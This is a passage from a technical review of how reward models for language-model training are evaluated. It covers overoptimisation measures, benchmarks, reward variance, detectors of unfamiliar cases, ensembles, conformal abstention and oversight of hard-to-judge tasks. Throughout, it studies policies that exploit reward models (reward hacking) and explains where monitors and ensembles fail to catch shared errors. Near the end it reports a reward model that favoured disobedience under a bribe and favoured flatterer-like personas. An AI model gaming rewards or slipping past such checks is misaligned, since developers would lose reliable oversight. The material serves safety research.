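Let $f(d)$ be the gain in gold reward when the gold reward itself picks the answer, and $g(d)$ the gain when the reward model picks it. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The team fitted a curve of the form $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ to each and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

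$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance tested. Suppose $f(d) = d(1 - 0.1d)$, $g(d) = d(1 - 0.2d)$ and $k = 2.5$. The area under $f$ is 2.60, the area under $g$ is 2.08, and $\gamma$ is 0.2, so the reward model misses a fifth of the available gain.

The name is slightly misleading, because the measure combines overoptimisation with an inability to recognise good answers. A reward model that picked at random would gain nothing and have a $\gamma$ of 1, although its gold reward would never rise and then fall.

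The team then built 16 accuracy tests from the same problems and calculated how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each one explained. These are six of them, for a policy specialised in mathematics:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 |
| The same answer, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.18 |
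| The same answer, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 |
| The rewritten answer | Nine from varied models | 0.94 |
| Three from varied models | Three from varied models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design used in the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, and the fourth follows RM-Bench. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so in the first design a reward model could pick the right answer by choosing the shorter one. A small reward model built by the OpenAssistant project did this, scoring 95.1% with the human solutions and 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote them. Its $\gamma$ was 0.99, which means its picks were hardly better than random.

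Several wrong answers from different models are more likely to expose a weakness in a reward model than one wrong answer rewritten in three styles, because the rewrites all contain the same mistake.

How well a test score predicts results also depends on how the test is scored. A strict test gives credit only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, while a lenient test averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. The strict version tracked $\gamma$ and best-of-n results better, and the lenient version tracked PPO results better. This makes sense because best-of-n uses only the top response, whereas PPO learns from the scores of good, middling and bad responses.

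Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. One design that explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. They reason that $\gamma$ depends on the optimisation method and its settings, so a test tuned to it may work only for that method. The reasoning is sound, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The team ran PPO with only nine or ten reward models per policy, far too few to distinguish 74% from 83%. For the mathematics policy, the PPO results also ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% on 500 problems, where the standard error of a single result is about 2 percentage points.

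A test of the approach outside mathematics used nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In coding, the approach predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. In safety, it ranked the reward models better than those two benchmarks, but the linear relationship between its scores and the results was not statistically significant.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each to control its quality. (This is not the team that studied hurried evaluators of computer programs.) Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured success as the gain in gold reward from optimising against the copy, divided by the gain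 from optimising against the gold reward directly.

Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could get quite different results. Calibration error hardly correlated with the results.

In one idealised case, accuracy would be enough. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example of 100 responses. Let $s$ be the share of a rise in score that reflects a real rise in quality, and $A$ the preference accuracy on random pairs. Then

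$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac12)\big).$$

An accuracy of 60% gives a share of about 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives about 90%. Wen and colleagues compared this relationship with their best-of-n results and found clear exceptions. Under heavy optimisation, the gold reward barely declined for some pairs but fell noticeably for others with similar accuracy.

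Suppose two reward models each rank the same 100 responses. The first reverses each successive group of three, starting with the best three, which puts 99 of the 4,950 pairs in the wrong order. The second ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst response first, which also misorders 99 pairs. Both models therefore order 98% of pairs correctly. Under best-of-100 sampling, the first picks the third-best response and the second picks the worst.

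Accuracy also ignores the distances between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely according to how its score compares with those of the policy's other responses, so the policy gets almost no signal when the scores are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance of the scores. Suppose one reward model scores four equally likely drafts 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both models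 rank the drafts the same way, but the first model's scores have a variance 680 times smaller, which makes the theorem's minimum time about nine times longer.

A problem arises when a reward model gives widely varying scores to responses in general but similar scores to those a particular policy tends to write. Multiplying every score by ten would not solve this, because developers usually normalise the scores anyway.

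Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve a policy than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model could, for example, rank one response correctly above all the others and get every remaining pair wrong. If that one response is excellent, training towards it still works. The proof assumes a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and exact rather than estimated training updates.

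An inaccurate reward model with widely spread scores can quickly push a policy in the wrong direction, so high variance isn't good in itself. But the theory explains how the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. It may also explain part of the effect of origin in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Best-of-n would avoid this problem because it uses only the ranking. Testing this explanation of the origin effect would require measuring the reward variance in those 17 runs.

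### Human votes and stated reasons

The results so far rest on answer keys, automated evaluations or artificial gold rewards. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine leading reward models label responses to the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. They used each model's labels to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users compared anonymous responses and cast 12,190 votes over six days.

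The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the untrained model's was 1178. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no improvement that users could detect. These four included the largest, with 340 billion parameters, and one with 20 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same family as the 20-billion one produced a trained model rated 1204.

The team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 earlier human votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the new ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. However, with nine reward models, the difference is negligible.

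Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. PPE had an advantage because its human votes and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena users, who may share tastes in style. When the team adjusted the ratings for style, their correlation with the human votes fell slightly and their correlation with checkable answers did not change.

Generative reward models also produce written reasons, which can be tested too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models that had almost identical accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. When a policy was trained with RRM-32B, the reward also rose steadily, but the policy's performance on independent tests collapsed.

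Lai and colleagues then checked the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly scores the sympathetic reply higher, but does so because of its bullet points. The reasons did not match a reference explanation in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. When the team counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons matched too, the correlation with the trained policies' performance rose from 0.37 to 0.95.

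That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the other six reward models, ordinary accuracy correlates with performance at 0.81 and the stricter measure at 0.90. Still, developers most need to predict a collapse, and ordinary accuracy gave no indication of this one. The language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, which is a weakness of the method. The team compared Gemini's judgements with people's on only 53 cases, where agreement was good. A reward model may also write a sound explanation that had little to do with its verdict.

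Training on verdicts alone can make a model's reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40% to 47%.

### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most about the original RewardBench. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on it predicted results fairly well, Frick and colleagues found a negative relationship, and Kim and colleagues found almost none for its mathematics problems. The choice of reward models probably explains much of this. Wen and colleagues used ten that ranged from clean to deliberately spoiled, which even a rough test can rank. Frick and colleagues chose theirs from among the high performers on RewardBench itself, so the scores differed too little to predict much. Kim and colleagues' reward models varied widely in quality, but they could identify the human solutions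 in the test by length.

The studies also used different optimisation methods. In best-of-n, the reward model ranks a handful of responses, as it does in an accuracy test. DPO uses the reward model once, to label responses from the original policy, while PPO uses it throughout training, on responses from a policy that keeps changing. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

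Researchers agree less on where test responses should come from. Frick and colleagues took the 32 responses to each checkable prompt from a single model, so that the errors would resemble those in real training. Kim and colleagues got better predictions by mixing responses from different models. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses. These results are about which test best ranks a set of reward models. To measure one reward model's error rate on one policy's responses, a developer still has to sample from that policy.

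The effect of origin is harder to reconcile. Kim and colleagues took reward models from many developers, and $\gamma$ still explained over 70% of the variation in PPO results. But they did not vary origin separately from quality, and they calculated $\gamma$ from the policy they went on to train, which a general benchmark doesn't use.

### Choosing between a score and a run

A test score is enough to choose a reward model for best-of-n if the test resembles the intended use. The prompts should be of the same kind, each right response should be compared with several varied wrong ones, and the candidate models' scores should differ by more than chance. The score doesn't show whether the chosen model is good enough. To support a claim about its error rate, evaluators still need to check the responses it selects directly, but they don't need a training run.

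If developers plan to train a policy against the reward model, they should use the score only to reject bad candidates. In Malik and colleagues' runs, scores below about 50 were associated with worse policies, but above that level a higher score did not predict a better policy. That cut-off is specific to their benchmark, policy and settings. Developers can look for their own by training short runs against a few reward models, including some trained on deliberately flipped labels. Before starting a full run, they should also compare the origins and training prompts of the reward model and the policy, measure the reward variance on the policy's own responses, and read a sample of any reasons the reward model gives.

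A training run is needed to support a claim about the trained policy or about how far it is safe to optimise. It is also needed to choose between reward models that have passed the screen, and whenever the reward model and the policy have different origins or were trained on different prompts.

Suppose the gas and electricity supplier has three candidate reward models, which score 72, 66 and 38 on a test of this kind. The first comes from another company's chat model, and the supplier built the other two from its own assistant. To pick the best of 16 drafts, the supplier should start with the first and have staff check the winning replies. For training, it should drop the third and do a run with each of the other two, without assuming that the one that scored 72 will do better. If it can do only one run, the candidate that scored 66 is probably the better choice.

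## Recognising unfamiliar cases while the reward model is in use

A reward model that passes every test before release will still have to score untested cases, because customers ask about new products and each policy update changes the policy's responses. Developers can add a detector, which gives every case a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The system can then ignore the reward model's score for a flagged case (abstain), send the case to a person, or store it for people to label before the next round of training.

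Most detectors flag unfamiliar cases, because nobody knows at the time which scores are wrong. But a reward model can score an unfamiliar case correctly and a familiar one wrongly. A billing question in Polish may be unlike anything in the training data and still get the right score, if what the reward model learned carries over between languages. In the invented grid of results for the gas and electricity supplier, the reward model ranked over half of the mid-month tariff comparisons wrongly when the worse reply was longer. A detector of unfamiliar cases would be unlikely to flag those comparisons, because they were ordinary questions in English.

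### Warnings from the scores themselves

The detectors that need the least computation use only the reward model's output. The simplest one flags a comparison if the reward model's confidence in its preferred response is near 50%.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how reliable this confidence remains when the inputs shift. They tested a small open reward model on the Reddit summaries, with the posts, the summaries or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

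| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar responses degraded the reward model's performance far more than unfamiliar prompts did. The team also inserted, deleted and replaced random words at increasing rates. When the summaries were lightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text, although it is unclear which summary is still better at that point. Confidence was therefore least trustworthy for slightly unfamiliar responses, which a policy probably writes as it drifts from the reference policy.

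LeVine and colleagues also adapted a detector from image classification, the energy score:

$$S = -\ln\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

The detection score is high, marking a comparison as suspicious, when the reward model gives both responses low rewards. A random comparison with translated summaries had a higher detection score than a random English one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated posts with English summaries, the figure was 63%. A threshold set, as is conventional, to accept 95% of the English comparisons also accepted 71% of those with translated summaries.

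The energy score has two further weaknesses for a policy in training. Adding 10 to scores of 2.0 and 0.9 changes the energy score from −2.29 to −12.29 but leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged. Optimisation also raises the reward model's scores, which lowers the energy score, so a policy's responses appear more familiar the more it exploits the reward model.

### Distance from known cases

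Other detectors use $h$, the reward model's internal representation of a case. Developers store the representations of some reference cases and measure how far each new one lies from them. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest few. The Mahalanobis distance compares $h$ with the reference cases' average $\mu$, allowing for how much they vary in each direction (their covariance $\Sigma$):

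$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

A difference of 3 is unremarkable in a direction where the reference cases have a standard deviation of 10, but extreme where their standard deviation is 0.5.

Detectors like these need only one model. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites direct comparisons in which such detectors matched or beat ensembles of models at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but that may not hold for reward models.

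Two variants avoid measuring distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats a token as supported only if its probability is above zero under the distribution of responses in the preference data. Neural networks give nearly every token some tiny probability, so users of this rule must choose a cut-off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses synthetic unfamiliar examples to train a reward model with a second output that labels each case familiar or unfamiliar. The model detected unfamiliar test cases about as accurately as an ideal detector, but developers have to know which categories to synthesise.

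*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that distance is a poor guide to error. It studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, a task close to ranking responses. An error predictor trained with distance as an input learned that the models' answers to distant cases were likely to be wrong. This was true for some shifts, but not for an easy set of new categories or for knowledge questions that looked familiar but drew confident wrong answers. The team then removed distance from the predictor and used it only to decide which threshold to apply to a case, but even that use made little difference.

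### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job, usually from different random seeds. Training pushes the models towards similar scores on familiar cases but constrains them less on others, so disagreement is a sign that a case is unfamiliar. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores.

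Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, included this disagreement in the score. They compared the members' mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, one member greatly overrates a reply. The last column subtracts half the variance from the mean.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
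|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploits one member | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

The mean still prefers the exploit, and the other two rules reject it.

The team repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, even after the team flipped 25% of the training labels, but the mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

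The ensemble members' scores must share a zero point before they are compared. If one member adds 3 to its score for every response to a prompt, the ensemble appears to disagree even though all its members rank the responses the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that developers often overlook this step.

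Eisenstein and colleagues also found the main limit of ensembles, which is that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to agree even on responses that other reward models score poorly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which is the kind that Coste and colleagues used.

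Even varying the pretraining of the ensemble's members did not prevent all exploits. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused a stock answer format. All the ensemble's members had learned these preferences from the same data.

The reason is clear if we write member $i$'s score as

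$$r_i = q + b + u_i,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ the error that all members share and $u_i$ the member's own error. The spread of the scores depends only on the $u_i$. If the members all overrate a reply by 3 points, they agree perfectly and the detector stays silent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for trained policies. As an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a shared bias, the policy approaches the one that best suits the biased score.

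*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly states the necessary assumption that some function of the measured uncertainty bounds the reward's error. Shared errors violate this assumption, and penalising disagreement can steer a policy towards them. Some detectors also fail at the easier task of recognising new subject matter. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that two earlier methods gave similar uncertainty in every domain, whether familiar or not. Developers should therefore test a detector on cases known to be unfamiliar before relying on it.

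### What the policy's hidden states can add

Huang and colleagues developed R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are the internal representations the policy computes while it writes a response. They found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the policy's deeper layers. R2M gives the hidden states more weight as training goes on. It raised the win rate on a standard chat test by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same reinforcement learning method without R2M, and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries.

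R2M outputs an adjusted score but no warning, so these gains do not show that hidden states can identify unfamiliar cases. R2M also makes near-equal scores less useful as a warning sign. Late in training, the reward model tended to score all the responses to a prompt almost equally, which would normally suggest that it was uncertain. R2M adds a training term that spreads those scores out, so the reward model looks more certain even though no person has labelled anything new.

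### How many flags are real

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, about 15%. This invented detector is much better than the one LeVine and colleagues tested. At a 5% false alarm rate, their detector caught about 29% of the comparisons with translated summaries, which here would mean 29 correct flags out of 524.

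How often a flag is correct depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. If a training run increases their share to 30%, the same detector raises 3,050 flags, of which 2,700 are correct. A detector that wastes reviewers' time on ordinary customer traffic may therefore be useful during training.

A detector that finds 90% of unfamiliar cases may still miss most of the reward model's errors. Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar cases and 9,900 familiar ones, and the reward model wrongly scores 30% of the unfamiliar cases and 4% of the familiar ones. That makes 30 + 396 = 426 errors. Suppose the detector flags 90 of the unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, about 500 familiar ones. If these false alarms are no more likely than other familiar cases to have wrong scores, the flagged cases include about 27 + 20 = 47 errors, or 11% of the total.

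### Accepting only verdicts with a known error rate

Someone who needs to limit errors can choose the threshold directly from measured errors. Conformal prediction does this with a calibration set, labelled cases that the developers did not use for training. In the simplest version, they measure how far the model's score for each case was from the right one. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a new score of 3.2 becomes the interval from 2.4 to 4.0. Such intervals contain the right score at least 90% of the time on average.

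A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied several versions of the method to language models that rated summaries from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one version's intervals for factual consistency were 1.15 points wide on average and contained the human rating 94% of the time. Its intervals for coherence were 2.87 points wide, on a scale that spans 4 points.

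When the reward model chooses between two responses, it can abstain from the doubtful choices. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this for language models acting as judges:

1. Collect comparisons with human labels.
2. Have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average its two probabilities that a given response is better. The nearer the average is to 50%, the greater the uncertainty.
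3. For each possible threshold, count the comparisons below it ($m$) and the wrong verdicts among them ($w$).
4. Choose the highest threshold for which $w \le \alpha m - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
5. In use, accept verdicts below the threshold and abstain on the rest.

With $\alpha$ at 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, up to 19 may be wrong. This is one fewer than 10% of 200, to allow for the possibility that the next verdict is an error.

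On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chat responses, a judge with 7 billion parameters was wrong 26.9% of the time when it answered every comparison. With the threshold, it answered only 24.6% of the comparisons, and 9.7% of those answers were wrong. A judge with 70 billion parameters answered 54.3% at almost the same error rate. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could still get an error rate above 10%.

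The same three researchers use a stricter rule in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). They accept a threshold only if the calibration data show with 95% confidence that the error rate is within the target. With 200 accepted verdicts and a 10% target, this permits at most 12 errors. Their judge checks factual answers. When it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold, and it abstains if it is still unsure. On one set of questions, with a 20% error target, this procedure raised the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter judge could settle from 7% to 82%. With a 5% target, the judge settled none. The proof of the 95% guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance. The researchers chose theirs by trying many pairs on the calibration data, so they also report a version that corrects for this.

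A judge's confidence can also become a less reliable sign of accuracy when it chooses among more responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges agreed with people more often when the judges were more confident. When a 72-billion-parameter judge chose among 5 summaries, agreement was lower at the higher confidence level in 14% of the comparisons between levels. With 20 summaries, the figure was 34%, where a random order would give 50%. They propose calibrating a shortlist that contains the best response with high probability, then picking from it or abstaining. If each stage may fail 10% of the time, the guarantee for an accepted pick is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The guarantee also requires the best response to be on the shortlist more often when the judge is more confident. The supplier, which chooses among 16 drafts, would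 need a guarantee of this kind.

### How optimisation breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The new case is then just as likely as any calibration case to have the largest error. The SCOPE experiments ensured exchangeability by randomly splitting the same data into calibration and new cases.

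Best-of-n selection alone violates the assumption. In the earlier example of choosing among 100 responses, the score plus or minus 1.645 contains the true quality of an ordinary response 90% of the time, but that of the highest-scoring response only about 44% of the time.

The developers can fix this by drawing 100 responses to each calibration prompt, having people judge the one that the reward model scores highest, and calibrating on those judgements. The calibration remains valid as long as the policy, the prompts and the number of responses per prompt stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every step, so calibration on a saved checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint.

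*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal intervals during training. The reward model predicts an interval for each response, and responses with wide intervals have less influence on the policy. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good reply scores 8.0 and a wordy, repetitive one scores 20.0, which raises the group's average to 9.0, so ordinary training discourages the good reply. Reducing the wordy reply's influence is sensible, but the coverage proof assumes that the policy's responses are exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from the reward model's training distribution. That assumption fails when the policy leaves that distribution, which is the problem the method is meant to address.

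### What the corrections achieve

The usual correction is to reweight the calibration cases. If one kind of response is three times as common now as it was in the calibration set, each calibration case of that kind counts three times. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) does this at every training step. A fixed judge reduces each response to a few coarse judgements, and a classifier estimates how much more common each combination of judgements has become. On a synthetic task with a 90% coverage target, the intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time over all of training. Every method compared used the same reweighting, so the result doesn't show how much the reweighting contributed to the coverage.

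Reweighting assumes that responses with the same coarse judgements remain equally good on average, and that no new combinations of judgements appear. A policy breaks the first assumption if it learns to write worse responses that earn the same judgements. The procedure would not detect this change without new labels. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that ordinary reweighting works poorly for inputs as complex as prompts.

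Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, measured the drawbacks of a cautious method that allows for uncertainty about how common each group of cases is. The method returns one of two verdicts, or both when it abstains. They tested it on 336 artificial changes in the mix of cases and 336 moves from one task to another.

| Shift | Method | Coverage below 90% | Verdicts returned on average |
|---|---|---|---|
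| Artificial mix | No correction | 44 of 336 | 1.65 |
| Artificial mix | CS-WCP | 13 of 336 | 1.74 |
| New task | No correction | 128 of 336 | 1.61 |
| New task | CS-WCP | 48 of 336 | 1.87 |
| New task | Simpler reweighting, tuned on 60 new labels | 11 of 336 | 1.92 |

Most of the gain on artificial mixes came simply from being more cautious. The uncorrected method with a slightly stricter target had 16 failures and returned as many verdicts as CS-WCP.

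Shihab and Afrin also proved that no method can be both informative and safe against every possible shift. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage no matter how the link between cases and correct verdicts changes. Either verdict might be correct for every new case, so the method must include each at least 90% of the time. It therefore returns at least 1.8 verdicts on average, which means that it returns both, and so abstains, on at least 80% of cases.

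Saeed and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee anything for unseen shifts, and report how often their method fails. It exceeded a 10% error target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. Thresholds on the model's highest probability, calibrated in the same way, failed in 5 to 15 tests, and conformal prediction sets failed in 9 to 14.

### Relabelling, and when earlier evidence lapses

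While the reward model is in use, people should label the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. Flagged cases are useful for training, but on their own they would give a distorted error rate. In the example with 585 flags, suppose reviewers find 47 wrong scores among the flagged cases and 16 in a random sample of 400 from the other 9,415. At that rate, about 377 of the unflagged cases have wrong scores, which brings the estimate to 424 in 10,000 cases, or 4.2%. Reviewing only the flagged cases would miss most of these errors.

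If there are too many flagged cases to label, developers should use more than one signal to choose among them. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that a single model's uncertainty and disagreement within an ensemble complement each other when developers choose which reasoning steps to label. Reviewers should not see the reward model's score, and developers should set aside some of the new labels for testing before training on the rest.

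Developers should also watch the stream of cases as a whole. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the rejection rate, disagreement between scorers, and cases with an unusually high reward but weak independent support. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in a window of 50 cases with how often it normally did. This simple test detected 95–99% of the changes in the mix of correct answers that detectors based on confidence and representations had missed. After an alarm, their system switches to a stricter threshold until people have labelled enough cases to set a new one.

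For the supplier, these rules would be reasonable:

| Event | Evidence that lapses | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the reward model, including its rubric, prompt or score normalisation | All its error rates and thresholds | Repeats the tests and the calibration |
| An update to the assistant, or a change from 16 drafts to another number | Results that depend on the assistant's replies | Labels new winning replies |
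| A new language, tariff or group of customers | Nothing for existing traffic, but no claim covers the new cases | Sends the new cases to staff until it has tested them |
| An alarm from the stream of cases | The current threshold, for the time being | Uses a stricter threshold and labels a random sample |
| A random sample with clearly more errors than the claim allows | The claim | Stops relying on the score for that use |

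A threshold can stay valid as it ages. In the work on judges that search the web, the researchers repeated their searches about three months later and found that fewer than half of the top pages were the same, yet the old thresholds still kept the error rate within every target. The researchers knew this only because they could check against labelled answers, so a supplier that sees no alarms should still label a random sample at regular intervals.

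Retraining on the new labels can also make the reward model worse on old cases. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if the updated model does significantly better on held-out new cases and loses no more than 5 percentage points on old ones. That margin would be far too loose for the supplier's filter, which may let through at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous replies. Relabelling also can't correct the reviewers' own errors, and a case too hard for them to judge will come back from review with a wrong label and no flag.

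## Evidence for cases that people cannot judge reliably

Every test described so far compares the reward model's scores with known answers. But developers also want reward models for cases where nobody can supply the right answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for people to tell whether it is safe to run. The gas and electricity supplier has a smaller version of this problem if customers ask whether a heat pump would save them money over 15 years. Staff can check the arithmetic in a reply, but not the forecast it relies on.

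According to Pfau (2025) in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, developers usually train a model on tasks that have a reliable check, use it on tasks that don't, and "sort of hope that it works out". They can improve on this by gathering indirect evidence, but each method requires an assumption that they can't test on the cases they care about.

| Approach | What developers do | What they assume |
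|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Test the reward model on many shifts with known answers | The shift to unjudgeable cases resembles these in whatever causes errors |
| Withheld answers | Train on easy or badly labelled cases, then test on hard ones whose answers they kept out of training | The real cases are no further from the training data than the test cases, and the real labels have similar faults |
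| Help for the judge | Use AI systems to break a hard question into parts that people can judge | Sound judgements of the parts lead to the right answer overall |

### Testing by analogy

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes using shifts that people can measure to predict how reward models will generalise to cases that people cannot judge reliably, much as engineers use wind tunnels to predict how aircraft parts will perform in the air. It introduces 69 such shifts in eight categories. Each shift pairs a training set with a different test set. Six categories cover large changes in skill, difficulty, response quality, context, encoding (such as a switch to Spanish) and similarity to ordinary internet text. The other two test for specific faults, namely reliance on misleading cues and a preference for unwanted personas, such as a flatterer.

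Results for the large changes were encouraging. The team trained a reward model, built on the 30-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-30B, to judge answers to easy visual-pattern puzzles. It reached 75% accuracy on much harder puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. When trained only on Python programming, it reached 84% on questions about US history.

Results in the two fault-finding categories were much worse. When the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey an instruction, the reward model ranked plainly disobedient responses higher. It also favoured common misconceptions, and when an instruction explicitly asked for a wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to favour personas resembling internet text, and that these personas usually, but not always, follow the instruction.

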